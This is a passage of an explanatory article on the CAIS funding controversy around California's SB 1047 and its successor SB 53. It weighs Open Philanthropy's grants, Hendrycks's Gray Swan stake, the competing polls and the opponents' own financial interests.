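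Newsom was right that the bill could not easily reach smaller models. Starting in 2027, the state could have changed the computing-power threshold, but apart from yearly adjustments for inflation, only new legislation could have lowered the $100 million minimum. Wiener replied that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really wanted stricter rules for small models, and blamed the veto on wealthy investors close to Newsom. Its evidence was the investors' ties to the governor and their opposition to the bill, but these fall well short of showing why he vetoed it.

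### The successor, SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to study the most advanced models, and in 2025 Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, rather than the 72 hours SB 1047 would have allowed. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and revives the plan for CalCompute. Late amendments cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Under SB 1047, the developer of a $100 million model could have been fined $10 million for a first violation.

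The CAIS Action Fund did not co-sponsor SB 53. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named the sponsors as Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and a newcomer, the Secure AI Project. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis, names the same three. Neither document explains why the Action Fund was not a sponsor. It had $1.8 million in net assets at the start of 2025, so lack of money was probably not the reason.

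## How did opponents use the funding against the Center, and does their case hold?

A few opponents of SB 1047 cited Open Philanthropy's grants as a reason to distrust CAIS. Many others attacked the bill's text without mentioning CAIS's donors. The grants were a good reason to check what CAIS said about the bill, but no critic produced evidence that Open Philanthropy had directed CAIS's work. The critics had a stronger case about Gray Swan, a company that Hendrycks had co-founded, but that dispute did not involve the grants.

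### Who raised the funding

Most of the argument about funding dates from July and August 2024, when the bill was before the Assembly. On 15 July, Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy funded CAIS and was well known for its ties to effective altruism. The article also quotes a tweet by Garry Tan, chief executive of the startup incubator Y Combinator: "EA just doing EA things." Tan was replying to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism, including groups that Jaan Tallinn had funded, and did not single out CAIS or Open Philanthropy's grants.

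Four days later, Gorrell (2024) wrote in the Pirate Wires article *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* that CAIS had received "around $10m" from Open Philanthropy. One copy is dated 19 June, but this must be a mistake for 19 July, because the article discusses testimony that Hendrycks gave on 2 July.

Ball used the figure "nearly $10m" in his essay, written after Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill on 16 August. *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, an article critical of the bill in the newsletter From the New World, repeats Ball's passage almost word for word. If anything, the critics understated the awards, which came to $10.6 million even without the exit grant.

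The bill's loudest opponent was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In June, one of its partners, Midha (2024), wrote in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that the bill was "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulated. He was referring to large technology companies and didn't mention CAIS's funders. A 14-page letter from a16z (2024) to Wiener on 2 August didn't mention them either. It argued that the bill was vague, unconstitutional and hard on startups.

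Other opponents made similar arguments. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* makes four objections, all to the bill's text. One is that the bill would gradually phase out the most advanced open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, the complaints from Meta, Google and startup founders concern legal risk, open-source software and California's economy. Discrediting CAIS's funding would neither strengthen nor weaken these objections.

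### Did Open Philanthropy steer CAIS?

The critics' best evidence is CAIS's dependence on one funder. Good Ventures supplied more than half of CAIS's revenue in 2023, the year CAIS set up its lobbying arm. Most of this was general support, which can pay for advocacy or free up other money for it. A charity that hopes for another grant has a reason to please its funder even if the funder gives no instructions. Open Philanthropy knew that CAIS did advocacy, and the exit funding it gave CAIS was due to run out just after the veto.

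On the other side, a funder that wanted to use CAIS to pass a bill would have had little reason to withdraw four months before it was introduced. Wiener had already announced his plans in an intent bill the month before the exit grant, which weakens this argument. Still, CAIS knew throughout the campaign that it had no renewal to protect, though it might have hoped to win the funder back.

The legal separation between CAIS and the Action Fund helps CAIS's case less. There is no known Open Philanthropy grant to the Action Fund, but Hendrycks led both organisations, and the Action Fund does not publish its donors' names.

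Hendrycks's views on AI were also public well before the bill, in CAIS's statement on extinction. But CAIS had already received three of the four grants when it published the statement, so the statement can't show what he would have said without them. Open Philanthropy most likely chose CAIS because it already agreed with CAIS's aims, and didn't use the grants to change them. That choice still matters, since a large funder can decide which views have staff to promote them, but it doesn't make those views insincere.

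Other donations to CAIS and its allies suggest that funding did not reliably lead to agreement on the bill. OpenAI donated to CAIS in the same year it opposed the bill. Tallinn provided Anthropic's early funding and helped found the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety group. Yet *The brewing storm over California’s AI bill* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that the institute's president accused Anthropic of "lobbying to gut SB1047".

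Neither Gorrell nor Ball cites a grant condition, message or meeting in which Open Philanthropy told CAIS what to say about legislation, and no such document is publicly known. They give a reason to examine CAIS's claims but don't show that the claims are false, since someone with a conflict of interest may still be right. For example, a sceptic could check Hendrycks's description of what the bill's audits would cover by reading the audit section.

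The funding matters more for claims that readers cannot check, such as CAIS's judgement of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Readers can reasonably give CAIS's word less weight on such claims and ask what researchers without the same donors think.

### The housing grants

Ball made a second funding claim, about Wiener. Wiener has long championed the YIMBY movement ("yes in my backyard"), which campaigns for more house-building. According to Ball, Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to YIMBY groups by late 2023. He says $500,000 of this had gone to the nonprofit California YIMBY by the time it sponsored SB 10, a housing bill by Wiener that became law in 2021. Ball concludes that, given this long relationship, it is "not surprising" that Wiener and effective altruists agree about AI.

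Even if the figures are right, this inference is weak. The money went to housing groups, not to Wiener, and it supported a cause he already believed in. Ball does not mention the housing work ever leading to a conversation about AI.

Better evidence of how people worried about AI reached Wiener comes from the bill's supporters. Astral Codex Ten says that its author's ex-girlfriend once explained AI risk to a state senator, evidently Wiener, and later heard that he had taken it to heart. Wiener told his followers on X that the bill began as "a grassroots effort" with help from people in San Francisco's "hacker houses", where young programmers live together. So people close to the AI safety movement did get an early hearing, but through the city's social scene, and the housing grants don't help explain it.

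### Did CAIS speak only for a narrow movement?

Ball also argued that CAIS belonged to an insular community and that almost everyone else with a stake in AI opposed the bill. He cited hundreds of academics, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, along with investors, startup founders, large technology companies and senior Democrats in Congress. Wiener claimed that the opponents were a small and noisy minority. Martin Casado, a16z's leading AI investor, replied that there was "massive public outcry".

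Both sides exaggerated. AI researchers were divided, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a letter calling the bill the "bare minimum" of regulation. More than 120 employees of leading AI companies also publicly supported the bill, though some of those companies opposed it.

In its review of 2024, the Center for AI Safety lists many supporters of SB 1047 with no obvious connection to effective altruism, including the service workers' union SEIU, the Iron Workers, the California Federation of Labor Unions, the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation. More than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign the bill.

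These supporters did not all share CAIS's reasons. Astral Codex Ten says that the first letter from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA read as though the union would back almost any bill against AI, because its members feared for their voices and jobs. Elon Musk's endorsement was not fully independent of CAIS. Hendrycks is a safety adviser to Musk's company xAI, and the two had discussed the bill a few days before the endorsement, according to Garrison Lovely in The American Prospect. CAIS's list of supporters also includes "77% of California voters", a figure from a poll that its lobbying arm commissioned.

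That poll was one of several, and their results depended heavily on the wording. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) told voters that companies would have to test for catastrophic risks, such as an AI system shutting down the power grid, and gave no argument against the proposal. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a poll promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce, told voters that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and gave no argument in favour. It also left out that the bill covered only the most expensive models. Wiener said that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber told Lovely that the question came from the bill's language on penalties.

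Two other polls gave voters both sides' arguments. The first was the *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI). AIPI is a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, so critics had reason to suspect the poll's wording too. AIPI then agreed with Ball on the questions for a second poll, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

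| Poll of Californians | Date (2024) | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for the CAIS Action Fund | 18–22 May | For only | 77% | Not published |
| AIPI | 9 July | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, promoted by the Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, with Ball | 13–14 September | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

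The last poll is the most trustworthy, because an opponent of the bill helped to write it. Support was broad, at 68% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans, but not very firm. When the pollsters gave more of each side's arguments, voters preferred the supporters' case by 54% to 28%. When they named prominent people on each side, the margin narrowed to 48% to 33%. In AIPI's July poll, 38% of respondents weren't sure how their legislators should vote.

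Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports even higher support than CAIS's poll, but it covers voters nationwide, and one of the bill's co-sponsors commissioned it.

The polls are good evidence against the claim that only effective altruists wanted the bill. They don't refute the narrower charge that a small group started and shaped it, because a small group can propose a popular bill. Most of the voters who approved of SB 1047 were also reacting to a paragraph a pollster had just shown them.

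### Did Hendrycks stand to profit?

Gray Swan sells tools for testing and securing AI models. The dispute over Hendrycks's stake in it took less than a month:

- **2 July 2024:** Hendrycks testified for SB 1047 before a legislative committee. Gray Swan had not yet launched publicly.
- **16 July:** Gray Swan launched with two products, Shade and Cygnet.
- **17 July:** Hendrycks denied on X that Gray Swan planned to offer the audits the bill would require.
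- **19 July:** Pirate Wires published Gorrell's article.
- **25 July:** Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake.

The bill's testing and audit rules would have created a new market. Hendrycks said that auditors would check whether a company had done what it promised, much as an accounting firm would, and would not judge the quality of its tests. Pirate Wires replied that such an auditor would still need test data, which a tool like Gray Swan's Shade could supply. Gray Swan could therefore have gained from the bill without auditing anyone.

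This was a fair point, and Hendrycks's denial did not answer it. Gray Swan (2024) went further, saying that it took no position on SB 1047, would never be a compliance auditor and had a business model "independent from the provisions of the bill". It added that Hendrycks would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity, and that he was divesting "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict".

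Pirate Wires also suggested that Hendrycks could gain control over how the state enforced safety standards, but this claim had much less support. The article originally said that the proposed state regulator could choose the auditors, which Pirate Wires had to correct. The market for audits would also have been small at first, since few companies could afford to train a model that the bill covered. An Assembly committee added the audit requirement, although earlier versions of the bill already required testing.

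Hendrycks did have a conflict of interest. For part of the campaign, he promoted the bill while owning a stake in a company that might have benefited from it, and the public could not easily have known this before the company launched. It is unclear whether he had told Wiener. He gave up the stake nine days after the launch, which removed the incentive for the last two months of the campaign, but not for the period when the co-sponsors were helping to develop the bill.

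Hendrycks does not seem to have replaced his Gray Swan stake with another. In November 2024, *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) quoted him as saying that he held no equity in the companies he advised. Scale AI paid him $12 a year and xAI paid him $1. Astral Codex Ten at first credited him with giving away about $20 million in equity over the conflict of interest, then corrected this in a footnote. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was xAI equity that Hendrycks says he turned down.

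### The opponents' own interests

By the same test, many opponents of the bill also had interests worth examining. In its letter to Wiener, a16z said its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. Lovely writes that a16z and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of small companies, although both had invested in OpenAI, which opposed the bill.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, wrote in Fortune that the bill's shutdown rule would "devastate the open-source community". Lovely writes in *Lies and deception* that Li did not disclose a16z's investment in her new $1 billion AI company. After the veto, Newsom named her first among his new AI advisers.

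Lovely also examined politicians' financial ties to the industry. Pelosi's household held between $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Three Democrats who led a congressional letter against the bill had received a total of about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, their investors and software firms that belonged to groups opposing it, including donations from the firms' employees. Lovely has an allegiance of his own, since Astral Codex Ten describes him as an effective altruist, but his figures come from public disclosures.

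The bill may not have threatened all these investments. Astral Codex Ten points out that shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq index. The day before, prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so the veto should have lifted these shares noticeably if investors thought the bill would do serious damage. This suggests that Pelosi's household had little to gain. The share prices are much weaker evidence about a16z, whose investments are largely in private startups.

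As with CAIS, the bill's text settles most of the opponents' claims. Midha falsely said in June that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for dangerous purposes. The bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty, a line that a16z itself quoted in its August letter. Brookings found that opponents had also misrepresented the shutdown rule and the range of developers covered. But a16z was right in August that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuned versions of large models. Legislators later added one.

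### The funding argument since 2024

By September 2026, critics had turned from CAIS's grants to effective altruism as a whole, and some of them were in the federal government. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, an under secretary there, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes these attacks as a way to discredit concern about AI before it leads to legislation. If that was the aim, the attacks had not obviously worked, since the article cites a recent Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

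News outlets also covered the donors again. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reported critics' accusations of a coordinated campaign of "AI doomerism". Two days later, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) linked groups that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic. In October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" by a network of political committees, charities and advocacy groups to win public support for slowing AI down.

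These accusations need more evidence than the ones from 2024 because shared donors can show that groups belong to a network, but a charge of coordination also requires evidence that they planned their work together. CAIS, at least, is not an ally of Anthropic today. In November 2026 it joined a public statement accusing the company of racing to build self-improving AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).
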